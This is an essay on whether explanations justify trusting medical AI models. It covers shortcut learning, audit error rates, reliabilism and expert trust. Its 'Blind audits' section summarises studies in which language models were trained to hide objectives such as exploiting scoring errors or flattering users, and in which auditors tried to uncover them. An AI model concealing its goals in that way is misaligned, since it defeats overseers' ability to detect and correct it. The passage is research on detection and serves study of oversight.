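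In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used the same training approach as several published models to train the COVID-19 models that relied on X-ray markers. The 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from one American hospital, and the 408 with it came from websites and figures in scientific papers, so the models could use any difference between the two sources to predict COVID-19. For one pair of X-rays, swapping the markers multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the uninfected patient and divided them by about 280 for the infected one. DeGrave and colleagues repeated the experiment with X-rays from a single region of Spain, expecting the models to learn fewer shortcuts, but those models also did much worse on X-rays from elsewhere.

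People could recognize these flaws with much less knowledge than they would have needed to justify trusting the models. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract of a talk about the pneumonia project, points out that nobody needs medical training to question the asthma rule. Someone who uses an explanation to justify an output has to know that the features in it are enough to give the right answer, while someone who doubts the output may only need to know that one feature important to the model is irrelevant to the question.

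### Cues that nobody suspects

She also has to notice that feature. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people find a shortcut they do not already suspect. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they added a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to every image of one class. They counted a model as flawed if adding the cue to other images changed its output to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

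When researchers knew about the tag and tested images that contained it, attribution maps from the flawed models highlighted it, but maps from sound models often did too. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each map resembled a perfect map of the cue, on a scale where 1 means identical. For photographs of dogs, four attribution methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on flawed models and between 0.73 and 0.81 on sound ones, so someone who saw the tag highlighted could hardly have told whether the model was using it. The difference was larger for X-rays of hands. On images without the tag, the maps showed no clear sign that anything was wrong, and none of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

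They also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a model that recognized dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had been warned about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
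| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw an explanation rated the flawed model a point lower than people who saw none. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that nobody clearly rejected the flawed model without a warning. The only group that clearly rejected it had received both a warning and scores for how much the model relied on named concepts, which can include a suspected cue. The students in the wolf study had something closer to a warning, because the two mistakes drew attention to the snow.

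The finding is disputed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure what explanations reveal, and argues that some post hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. Researchers can also test for particular shortcuts directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports such tests on four collections of chest X-rays. In one, differences in sharpness and contrast revealed which patients had COVID-19. The tests found no shortcuts in the other three, but those collections could still contain shortcuts that the researchers didn't test for.

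### What a clean review is worth

Suppose that 20% of the models a hospital might buy rely on a shortcut. The hospital has someone review the explanations of each model before buying it. If there is a shortcut, the reviewer finds it 60% of the time. If there is none, she still raises an alarm 10% of the time. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Shortcut | No shortcut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
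| Alarm | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Clean review | 80 | 720 | 800 |

Of the 200 models that cause an alarm, 120 have a shortcut, so an alarm raises the chance that a model has one from 20% to 60%. Of the 800 that pass, 80 have a shortcut, so a clean review lowers the chance from 20% to 10%. An alarm therefore changes the hospital's estimate by 40 percentage points, while a clean review changes it by only 10.

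Part of this difference comes from how often each result occurs. The hospital's estimate before the review already accounts for both possible results, so the two changes, weighted by how likely each is, must cancel out. Clean reviews are four times as common here as reviews that find a problem, so each one changes the estimate by a quarter as much.

How reassuring a clean review is depends on the reviewer's two rates. If d is the chance that she detects a shortcut and f the chance of a false alarm, then:

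odds of a shortcut after a clean review = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

With the rates above, a clean review lowers the odds of a shortcut from 1:4 to 1:9, a probability of 10%. If she detected 95% of shortcuts, the probability would fall to about 1%. If she detected only 15%, as might happen with a cue nobody suspects, it would still be about 19%. If d and f were equal, a clean review would be no evidence either way. In general, a clean review supports trust only to the extent that it would have found a flaw if there had been one.

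### Blind audits

To measure such rates, researchers give a model a flaw and see whether investigators who don't know about it can find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the automated scoring that developers use in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its parameters and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), only the three teams with fuller access found the objective. Their evidence came from the model's internal activity, prompts designed to expose the objective, and searches of the training data.

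The training data included documents describing the scoring errors, so those teams had evidence to find that an ordinary shortcut would not leave. All four teams also examined the same flawed model, so the study does not measure how often they would have raised a false alarm.

Sheshadri and colleagues automated this kind of test. They trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model many times, making ten guesses at the end of each investigation. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool, which sent the model many varied texts to continue. Tools for reading internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting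 tools. Averaged over all the tools, success ranged from 51.3% for the models easiest to audit to 22.2% for the hardest. If the hospital's reviewer detected only 22% of shortcuts, a clean review would lower the chance of a shortcut from 20% to 18%.

The agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, and every model had something to find. *AuditBench* therefore gives no rate of false alarms, but other recent tests suggest that it can be high. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read answers from a model with no hidden behaviour and correctly concluded this only about half the time. If the hospital's reviewer raised false alarms that often and detected 90% of shortcuts, a clean review would be more informative than an alarm. A clean review would lower the chance of a shortcut to 5%, while an alarm would raise it only to 31%.

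*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) measured both kinds of error. Liu and Yang trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare and made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a group of patients, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value, such as a certain age. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times, using only the model's predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, but it also listed problems in 21 of the 24 audits of models without a planted flaw. If the hospital treated every listed problem as an alarm, an alarm would raise the chance of a flaw from 20% to only about 22%.

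Most of these extra reports described something real in the model. Of the 1,089 that a program could check, 60% failed, but mainly because the jumps in risk they described were real but too small to count. Only 15% described something that the program could not find in the model. A report of a particular flaw can therefore be tested, just as DeGrave and colleagues tested the X-ray markers by swapping them. If the test confirms the flaw, the hospital may be almost certain of it. A clean review gives the hospital nothing to test in this way. This is a better reason to expect explanations to be more useful for doubt than for trust, and it applies even when reviewers raise many false alarms.

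Detection rates for planted flaws may overstate how often natural ones would be found. Liu and Yang's prompt described the three kinds of problem to look for, and a simple program written to find those three found all 24 flaws. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied mistakes that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 model, for instance, misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers changed the names "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b". Three tools for reading a model's internal activity did not help an AI agent predict which changes to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour, although tools of the same kinds had helped investigators find planted behaviours.

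Karvonen and colleagues suggest that training a model to have a hidden behaviour leaves unusual traces in its activity, which an investigator can spot because nothing in the prompt explains them. Natural mistakes usually come from something in the prompt, and interpretability tools rarely identified it as the cause. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, says that making such tools clearly useful to AI investigators is an open challenge.

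### Repeated and varied reviews

Defenders of explanations can reply that a model can be reviewed more than once. If a second, independent reviewer with the same rates checks the models that the first one passed, she will pass 32 of the 80 flawed models and 648 of the 720 sound ones. The chance of a shortcut after two clean reviews is then 32 in 680, or about 5%. After a third, it is about 2%. Several independent reviews can therefore justify considerable trust, even though each one is weak evidence.

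The calculation assumes that a shortcut one reviewer misses is no more likely than any other shortcut to escape the next reviewer. Repeating a review does not make this true. In Liu and Yang's study, GPT-6 Astra audited each flawed model three times. It found 23 of the flaws in all three audits and missed the other one, the smallest of the reversed risk factors, in all three. With reviews like these, the hospital would still be at 10% after three clean results, as it was after one.

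Using different methods works better because they miss different things. In *AuditBench*, an agent investigated models for behaviours such as deferring to users who are wrong. It identified this behaviour in 17 of 64 investigations when it could only chat with the models, and in 41 when it could also read summaries of longer test conversations. For models that withheld information to protect animals, adding the summaries reduced its successes from 60 to 37. It relied on them too much and asked the models fewer questions of its own. Two separate investigations, one with each tool, would probably have caught more than one agent using both.

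The X-ray study shows how an explanation can contribute to such a combination. Tests on X-rays from other hospitals showed that the models relied on something misleading, but didn't identify it. The tests also missed one shortcut, shoulder position, because infected patients' shoulders tended to sit higher in the image in both collections. The attribution maps highlighted the shoulders, and DeGrave and colleagues confirmed their effect by moving them in an X-ray. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) report the more modest view that explanations are a sanity check and that other methods, such as preparing the data better or detecting inputs unlike those in training, prevent such failures more efficiently.

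Different kinds of checks on a model can all miss the same flaw. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, even at new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 at every hospital, a model could use sex as a shortcut and still pass tests at each one. A saliency map that highlighted the chest would look just like one from a model that had found signs of disease. To discover the shortcut, someone would have to suspect it and then compare the model's results for men and women separately.

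## Trusting a reliable model without an explanation

A hospital can check how often a model's outputs are correct even if it cannot work out how the model produces them. Reliabilists, who judge a belief by how often the process behind it produces true beliefs, think a good record of accuracy can be enough to justify trust.

*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. A novice and an expert bird-watcher see the same bird, and both correctly believe it is a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, while the expert matches what she sees against years of experience. Only the expert's belief is justified, even though she could not describe how her brain does the matching. Smart and colleagues argue that the same is true of a well-trained model that recognizes birds, and that people who adopt opaque models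 already treat them as reliabilists would.

### From process reliabilism to computational reliabilism

Alvin Goldman set out the best-known version, process reliabilism, in 1979. He later compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. Someone who gets a good cup from such a machine today can expect another tomorrow, but not if the cup came by luck from a bad machine. Reliability is a tendency over many cases, so a reliable process may still fail sometimes.

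A hospital cannot observe a tendency directly, so it needs evidence of one. Durán and Formanek proposed computational reliabilism in 2018 to say what that evidence is. They were writing about computer simulations, programs that imitate something such as the climate or an epidemic in more steps than anyone could check. They name four sources of evidence, all of them outside the computation:

- **Verification and validation.** To verify a simulation, researchers check that the program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve. To validate it, they compare its results with measurements of the real thing.
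- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several models on different assumptions and see which results the models share. One team compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one with individual people and their contacts, the other with whole populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the simulation of whole populations put the share of people infected 5 to 10% higher.
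- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.** Programmers keep techniques that have worked and drop those that have failed. Someone simulating a computer network can look at how earlier designs performed before choosing one.
- **Expert knowledge.** Experts choose the assumptions that go into a simulation and judge whether its results fall within a plausible range.

Durán and Formanek weigh these kinds of evidence differently. Expert knowledge is weak evidence by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic, while verification relies on mathematics. In climate science, however, expert knowledge counts for more because there is little data for validating models. Robustness also has limits. The two epidemic simulations started from the same initial conditions, so a mistake in those conditions could have made both wrong while they still agreed.

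Durán extended the theory to machine learning in 2025 and sorted the evidence into three types of reliability indicator. One type is technical performance, which includes how developers collected the data and tested the algorithm. For example, developers can compare a model's forecasts of how a disease will progress with the records of earlier patients with the same form of it. The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine is an example of bad technical performance. Its makers had not tested the software well enough to catch bugs that led to overdoses, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to prevent harm when the software failed.

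Another type of indicator is scientific practice, meaning how far the algorithm draws on accepted knowledge. BenevolentAI, which suggested baricitinib for COVID-19, uses known relationships between genes, diseases and drugs. Durán imagines a version that suggests a drug from patterns in data alone, and thinks researchers should not believe its suggestion until clinical trials and other research support the drug. Wu and Zhang's model of criminal faces does badly on this indicator because it has no connection to research on crime.

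The remaining type is social and concerns what happens when other people examine the outputs. After BenevolentAI suggested baricitinib, other researchers warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against viruses such as herpes, a particular danger for patients with poor immunity. The team behind the suggestion largely accepted the warning, and further laboratory tests supported using the drug.

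Durán thinks that no single indicator guarantees reliability, and he admits he has no general way to weigh the indicators when they conflict. If a model had excellent test results but no basis in medical knowledge, a hospital would have to decide for itself whether to trust it. Some of the indicators are also not strictly external. To learn that BenevolentAI uses known relationships between drugs and diseases, someone has to know what its developers put into it, without having to trace how it arrived at baricitinib.

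Durán also distinguishes reliability, which he defines as a propensity to give true outputs, from a track record, which is only evidence of it. A model that is right 80% of the time has about an 11% chance of getting ten cases in a row right, so a short run of successes is weak evidence of reliability. A long record also may not carry over to a new place. Durán reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommends cancer treatments, succeeded in the United States, but that only a fraction of its outputs in South Korea and Denmark came close to the local doctors' best judgment. Some of those doctors may have been wrong, but a hospital in Seoul could not rely on the American results alone.

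### Medicines that work by unknown means

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain. They have prescribed lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, and how it works is still uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London argues from such cases that hospitals should choose models by their tested accuracy. He adds that theories about why a treatment works can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible made cancer less likely to return. They gave up this theory only after clinical trials showed it was false.

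Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies that a drug is different from the decision to prescribe it. A doctor may not know how lithium works, but she can explain why she prescribes it, for example by saying it has helped patients with similar symptoms. A model helps to make decisions, so Buijsman thinks it is more like an MRI scanner than a drug, and people can explain in detail how an MRI scanner works.

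A doctor's reason for prescribing lithium is its record of success, and a doctor who uses a well-tested model can give the same kind of reason. An important difference between the drug and the model is how they are tested. A randomized trial compares patients who receive a drug with similar patients who do not, so it measures whether the drug helps them. Testing a model on stored photographs measures how often it is right, but not whether patients do better when doctors use it. Aspirin is also the same molecule in every hospital, whereas a model can become less accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner. These differences are reasons to test models more thoroughly and more often, but not obviously reasons to require explanations.

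Krishnan reaches a similar conclusion in *Against Interpretability* (2020). As Buijsman describes her argument, people want explanations for several purposes, each of which they can achieve in other ways. They can justify believing a model's outputs by its reliability, as reliabilists do. They can find discrimination by comparing results for different groups and examining the training data. They can decide how much weight to give a model's output relative to a doctor's opinion by finding out which signs each uses.

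Suppose the dermatologist and the skin software are each right about 80% of moles. If their errors are independent, they are right in about 94% of the cases where they agree. If they use the same signs and always make the same mistakes, that figure stays at 80%. Knowing which signs the software uses is therefore useful, but that knowledge is already a very partial process explanation. Krishnan's argument shows that people can do without the steps of the computation, but it doesn't show that they need no account of what a model responds to.

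Buijsman's main objection is about single outputs, since a model that is accurate overall may do badly on unusual cases. Software can detect that a case is unusual, but not whether the model has handled it sensibly. Someone who knew why the model gave its output and knew enough about the subject might be able to tell. Buijsman grants that it is partly an empirical question whether people spot more mistakes this way.

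### A doctor in the clairvoyant's position

The simplest form of process reliabilism implies that BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman, is justified in believing that the President is in New York because his clairvoyance is reliable, even though he has no reason to think it is. Suppose a doctor finds an unlabelled program on her computer, runs a photograph of a mole through it and believes the output. Even if the program happens to be very reliable, she seems no more justified than Norman.

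In his 1979 paper, Goldman says that a belief is not justified if the believer had another reliable way of thinking available that would have led him to give it up. This helps explain why Norman's belief that the President was in New York is unjustified, since he would probably have given it up if he had considered how little evidence there is for clairvoyance. The condition helps less with the doctor, because she might reflect that programs on hospital computers are usually well tested and reasonably keep some of her confidence.

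Computational reliabilists can say that she lacks evidence of reliability. Durán and Formanek hold that a user need not justify the steps of a computation, but a researcher who considers a verification method reliable must be able to say why. Nobody at the hospital can give any reason for trusting the unlabelled program.

This answer depends on who must have the reasons. Suppose the manufacturer tested the program thoroughly, but the doctor has never heard of the tests. According to Durán's 2025 definition, an output is justified if a reliable algorithm produced it, and developers make an algorithm reliable by using the indicators. By that definition, the doctor's belief would be justified even though nothing has changed from her point of view. If she must instead know about the tests, computational reliabilists agree with internalists that she needs reasons of her own, which is a sensible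 position but gives up the simple view that reliability is enough.

The demand for reasons also leads to a regress, because the methods that show a model to be reliable must themselves be reliable. Durán and Formanek use the example of a simulation that models how neighbourhoods become segregated. It starts from a random arrangement of households, so a faulty random-number generator would spoil the results. They admit they cannot say where such a chain of justification ends.

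Defenders of explanation face a regress too. Buijsman discusses Durán and Jongsma's argument that a user who sees a highlighted image needs a reason to believe that the highlighting describes the model, and then a reason to trust that reason. He replies that some explanations are plainly true of part of the model's behaviour, such as that a certain change to the input changes the output. A reliabilist can stop her own regress similarly. Pathologists' reports on moles do not depend on the skin software, so the clinic can use them to test the software without first showing that the software is reliable.

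### Which cases fix the rate

Suppose the skin software is right for 95% of patients overall, but for only 55% of the 5% of patients whose moles are on scarred skin. For 10,000 patients, the results are:

| Patients | Right | Wrong | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarred skin | 275 | 225 | 500 | 55% |
| Other skin | 9,225 | 275 | 9,500 | about 97% |
| All | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 | 95% |

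The software classifies a mole as harmless on a patient with scarred skin, and the doctor believes it. The process that produced her belief can be described as "using this software", which is right 95% of the time, or as "using this software on scarred skin", which is right little more than half the time. Both descriptions are true, and process reliabilism does not settle which one determines whether her belief is justified. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

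Choosing the narrowest description does not solve the problem. The doctor could narrow the class of outputs by the patient's age, the position of the mole and the time of day until it contained only this one. The software's accuracy in that class would be either 100% or 0%, so a belief would be justified exactly when it was true.

Patients can also be grouped by whether they have a given disease. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, points out that if 2% of patients have the disease, any model that rarely reports it will usually be right. A model that always outputs "healthy" would be right for 98% of patients but wrong for every patient who has the disease.

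A practical rule is to use the narrowest class that affects accuracy and has enough data. Scars affect accuracy a lot here, so the doctor should use the 55% figure. But narrower classes contain fewer cases. If the clinic had tested the software on only 20 patients with scars and it had been right about 11 of them, the true rate could plausibly be from about 34% to 74%. With 500 such patients and the same accuracy, the range would be about 51% to 59%.

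This rule works well enough for hospitals, but it is not pure reliabilism, because it makes justification depend on what data people have. It also requires someone to think of checking whether scars matter. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient allow more than a million combinations, and no clinic could test them all. An explanation can help people choose which to test. If engineers learned that the software relied on a sharp boundary between the mole and the surrounding skin, they might guess that scars would cause errors. They would then have to test it on patients with scars to learn the error rate.

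### The user, the stakes and the reasons

Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that Durán and Formanek were wrong to attribute reliability to the computation alone. Beliefs come from a person and a system together, so the same output can be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another. In Schmidt and Blatt's example, a police officer steers a robot through a building that may contain a dirty bomb, and the robot's software labels an object on his screen "door, 100%". An inexperienced officer may feel certain that it is a door, while someone who knows the system's limitations will be more cautious.

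If a doctor accepts every output of the skin software, she is right 95% of the time. Her colleague knows that scars cause the software to make errors, so he sends patients with scars for a biopsy and accepts the software's output only for the rest, which makes him right about 97% of the time. He does not need to know why scars cause errors.

Computational reliabilists can accept this objection by including the user in the process whose reliability they assess. Schmidt and Blatt note that Durán seems to have since moved in this direction. A hospital then cannot rely on a manufacturer's accuracy figure alone and must also find out how its own doctors use the outputs. Grote similarly holds in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem insofar as it makes a model less likely to work in new settings or worsens the decisions clinicians make with it.

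Schmidt and Blatt also criticise the theory for not saying how reliable is reliable enough. They think this depends on the stakes, and give a well-known example. On Friday, a woman wants to deposit a cheque but goes home without queuing because she remembers that her bank is open on Saturdays. If a mistake would cost her a small fine, people tend to say that she knows the bank will be open. If a mistake would be disastrous, they tend to say that she does not know and should check, although her memory is equally good in both cases. The view that practical stakes affect knowledge or justification is called pragmatic encroachment.

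Opponents reply that the stakes affect only what she should do. Doctors' decisions fit this reply fairly well. If missing a melanoma is 20 times as bad as removing a harmless mole, it is better to remove any mole with more than a 1 in 21 (about 5%) chance of being cancer. If missing a melanoma were 40 times as bad, the threshold would fall to about 2.4%, but the evidence about the mole would be the same. Whichever side is right, a hospital should demand a lower rate of the errors that do the most harm.

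In a related objection, Paul Humphreys argues that a few egregious errors can count against an algorithm's reliability, however rare they are. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) tries to answer this objection. Two skin cancer models could each be wrong 1% of the time, but one might be wrong only about moles that divide experts, while the other sometimes classifies a large, bleeding melanoma as harmless. The second model's errors do more harm. They also suggest that the model is not responding to the signs of cancer that doctors thought it was, which is a reason to doubt that its 1% error rate will hold elsewhere.

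Finally, Schmidt and Blatt accept the requirement to give reasons for thinking a process reliable, because people who use a system responsibly cannot just hope that it is reliable. Most users could not assess a validation study, so they have to rely on institutions that certify systems. Certifiers need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which lists a system's main parts, the important design choices, the problems its developers expect and what they have done about them. Computational reliabilists therefore need some transparency, but they do not have to explain how the system computed each output.

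### Moral justification

Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify believing a model's output, so they think many calls for explainability are misplaced. But they argue that reliability does not morally justify a decision that seriously affects someone. For example, courts deciding whether to release a prisoner use scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely he is to commit another crime. They argue that the prisoner must be able to contest such a decision and that someone must be accountable for it. He cannot argue with the program or tell it about circumstances that lower his risk. Even if its predictions are accurate for 10,000 prisoners, they do not show why he in particular would offend again.

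A reliabilist can agree, since her theory is about when beliefs are justified, not how courts should treat people. Smart and colleagues propose to fix the problem by surrounding the model with human procedures, which they call a moral "wrapper". For example, an official could hear the prisoner's new evidence and overrule the score. Their objection therefore shows that an accurate model is not enough, but it does not show that what's missing is an explanation of how the model works.

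### Whether a record gives knowledge of a single case

Even if a model's record justifies believing an output, the believer may not know it is true. Vandenburgh gives Bertrand Russell's example of a stopped clock. A woman glances at a clock that has stopped at 8:14 and believes it is 8:14, which happens to be true. Her belief is justified because clocks are usually reliable, but she does not know the time because the clock would have shown 8:14 whatever the time was.

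Many philosophers explain such cases with the safety condition, under which a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. This sense of "safety" is unrelated to AI safety. A belief is unsafe if it is false in some situations that differ only slightly from the actual one and in which the person forms the same belief in the same way. If the woman had looked a minute later, she would still have believed that it was 8:14, and she would have been wrong.

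Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that a process can be reliable without being safe. He describes a parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails on every jump. Nobody would accept a 1% chance of death even if the parachute never came close to failing on the other jumps, so his lottery example separates reliability from safety better. Someone who believes that her ticket has lost only because the odds are so long does not know that it has lost, since a slightly different draw would have made it the winner. She would know if she read the result in a respected newspaper.

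Suppose a lottery ticket has a one in ten million chance of winning, and a newspaper misprints the result once in a hundred thousand times. Believing the newspaper's report that the ticket lost would lead to more errors than relying on the odds, yet most people would say that only the newspaper's reader knows the ticket lost. If they are right, a less reliable method can give knowledge when a more reliable one doesn't, and no accuracy figure can by itself guarantee knowledge of a single case.

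Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, apply the safety condition to medicine. In their example, an opaque AI system predicts a patient's risk that breast cancer will return. The doctor has evidence that the system is reliable, but systems can malfunction, he cannot check the output, and a mistake could be very serious. They conclude that if his belief is true, it is true by luck, so he does not know. Their version of the condition, Safety*, requires that the belief could not easily be false relative to the doctor's own perspective.

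If the system is working and could not easily have malfunctioned, the doctor's belief is safe in the ordinary sense. Safety* adds the internalist requirement that the doctor be able to tell that this is so. That may rule out too much, since few doctors can check the result of a blood test themselves, and it would be odd to deny that they ever know a patient's blood sugar. Laboratory staff regularly check the analyser against samples whose values they know, which might meet this requirement, but a hospital can check its AI system the same way, using cases whose outcomes it knows, and nobody has to understand the system to do that.

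Pritchard's own argument is about generative AI, which includes the models behind chatbots. He accepts that these models are generally reliable, but they sometimes make things up, including sources that do not exist, and usually withdraw the claim as soon as a user points out the error. He takes this as a sign that they are indifferent to truth, and concludes that false outputs could easily occur. So someone who believes an output only because a model produced it does not gain knowledge, though she can if she also checks the output independently.

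This conclusion is probably too general. How easily a model could have been wrong depends on the question. If it gives the right capital of France however a user phrases the question, a belief based on its answer seems safe. Its reference for an obscure quotation may change each time, and a belief based on that would be unsafe even if one answer were correct. Pritchard can call every output unsafe because some are only if he treats them all as results of one process, and the generality problem makes that hard to defend. Why a source makes mistakes also matters little for safety. A human expert who cares about the truth but often confuses two dates is not a safe source for those dates.

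Pritchard also argues that models do not see as people do, because changes to an image too small for people to see can alter a model's description of it. Vandenburgh argues that the mere possibility of such manipulation does not show that a model's outputs are unsafe. A skilled forger can deceive people too, yet people still know many things by looking. Whether the outputs are safe depends on how likely anyone is to manipulate the images where people use the model. This may be quite likely on social media but not in a hospital with secure scanners.

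### The comparison with bare statistics

If a bus causes a crash and the only evidence of whose bus it was is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the city's buses, most people think a court should not hold the company liable. The belief that one of the company's buses was responsible is probably true, but it is not suitably connected to the crash. Vandenburgh suggests that a model's output can be like this belief. A diagnostic model might be accurate mainly because the disease is rare, or because it relies on something that only tends to accompany the disease.

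The comparison to the bus case fits some models much better than others. The 80% figure would have been the same whichever company's bus had crashed. But if the skin software flags 90% of cancers and 5% of harmless moles, its output depends heavily on the mole in the photograph, so it is more like an eyewitness who is sometimes wrong. A model that responds only to the type of camera is closer to the bus statistics, because at a clinic with one camera it would give the same output whether or not the mole was cancerous. Vandenburgh himself compares only some models to the bus case.

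Vandenburgh thinks the difference matters because people need knowledge before they can stop investigating and act. This is plausible for courts, but doctors often have to act without knowledge, as when they remove a mole that is probably harmless. When a doctor cannot form a safe belief, an accurate probability is the best guide to choosing a treatment. The safety condition is therefore a reason for doctors to look for more evidence when they can, but it does not show that relying on a well-tested model is wrong when they cannot.

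### Whether an explanation would make the belief safe

An explanation does not change the model, so it can make the dermatologist's beliefs safer only if it changes which outputs she accepts. For example, if she rejects an output whenever the highlighted pixels are outside the mole, she will avoid some false beliefs. This works only if the explanation is faithful to the model and she can recognize an irrelevant feature.

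Even a faithful explanation can make a safe output look unsafe. Vandenburgh describes a model that has to report whether x is 0 or 1. Its inputs are x and an irrelevant number y, which is also 0 or 1. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and outputs 1 if z is greater than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. When x and y are both 1, z is 1.3, and an explanation could correctly include y's contribution. But if y had been 0, z would have been 1 and the output would have been the same. When x is 0, z is always 0, so the model is never wrong even though it uses an irrelevant input.

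An explanation can also look right when the model's output is unsafe to trust. Vandenburgh imagines a model that detects COVID-19 from chest X-rays but mistakes SARS, another lung disease, for it. Suppose it flags 90% of patients with either disease and nobody else. At a hospital with 100 COVID-19 patients and one SARS patient, about 99% of flagged patients have COVID-19. If the hospital had 50 SARS patients instead, only 67% would. An explanation might highlight diseased parts of the lungs in both cases, and a doctor would see nothing wrong with it. To learn that her belief that a flagged patient has COVID-19 was unsafe, she would need to know how common SARS was at her hospital and how the model classified it.

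An explanation could do more to satisfy Safety*, since that condition concerns the doctor's own perspective. If the doctor in Schmidt and colleagues' example could see which facts about the patient had raised the predicted risk, and knew that those facts do increase the actual risk, he would have some protection against a malfunction. But an independent test could also protect him, and it might catch errors even when the explanation looked reasonable. Pritchard makes a similar point about skydivers, who carry a reserve parachute. If each parachute opens 99% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail about once in 10,000 jumps, and the skydiver does not need to know how either of them works.

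## Whether non-experts can judge a model's expertise from explanations

A patient at home with a photograph of his mole cannot test skin-diagnosis software against pathologists' reports, as a hospital can. If one chatbot answers that the mole is harmless and another that it is probably melanoma, he has to decide which to believe. He is a novice, someone without the expertise to check a claim in the domain. He needs to know which chatbot has more algorithmic expertise, the ability to answer questions in a domain correctly more often than its user could. Bell (2026) points out in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that people now have to choose among AI systems much as they have always had to choose among human experts.

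The human version of this problem is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether one man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. John Hardwig argued in the 1980s that laypeople always rely on experts blindly. The reliabilist Alvin Goldman disagrees in *Experts* (2001). A juror who did not see a crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and how good his eyesight is. Goldman asks whether novices can find similar evidence about experts who disagree, without becoming experts themselves.

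For Goldman, an expert has a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to work out true answers to new questions. Having slightly fewer false beliefs than other people is not enough. Algorithmic expertise is weaker because it compares a model only with its user. A model that classifies 60% of moles correctly has algorithmic expertise relative to a patient who would classify half of them correctly, but the patient would be unwise to rely on that model alone.

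### Direct and indirect justification

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot assess whether it is true, and exoteric if he can. The patient can look at old photographs to check whether his mole has grown, but he cannot check whether a certain pattern of pigment suggests melanoma. Experts' arguments contain many esoteric statements, and novices are also bad at judging how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion.

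An argument can justify a novice's belief in two ways. In direct justification, he becomes justified in believing the premises and in thinking that they support the conclusion. In indirect justification, he infers from the way an expert argues that she knows more than her opponent, and so that her conclusion is more likely to be right. For example, a patient might watch two doctors debate. Whenever Dr Ahmed offers evidence, Dr Brown has an apparent rebuttal, but Dr Ahmed never rebuts Dr Brown. The patient can't tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but the pattern gives him some reason to think that Dr Brown knows more.

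Direct justification gives the patient an output justification because it gives him reasons for the claim itself. Indirect justification gives him a reason to trust the person making the claim. Goldman's answer to Hardwig depends on indirect justification: a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have his own reasons for thinking that hers are good.

### Explanations that are too full or too simple

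In her doctoral thesis, *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, Seger (2022) asks how explanations could justify a novice's belief in what an expert or an AI system tells them. In her example, a physician proposes a cancer treatment with particular drugs, doses and timings. Even if the physician explained the treatment in enough detail to establish that it was right, the patient probably could not tell that she had.

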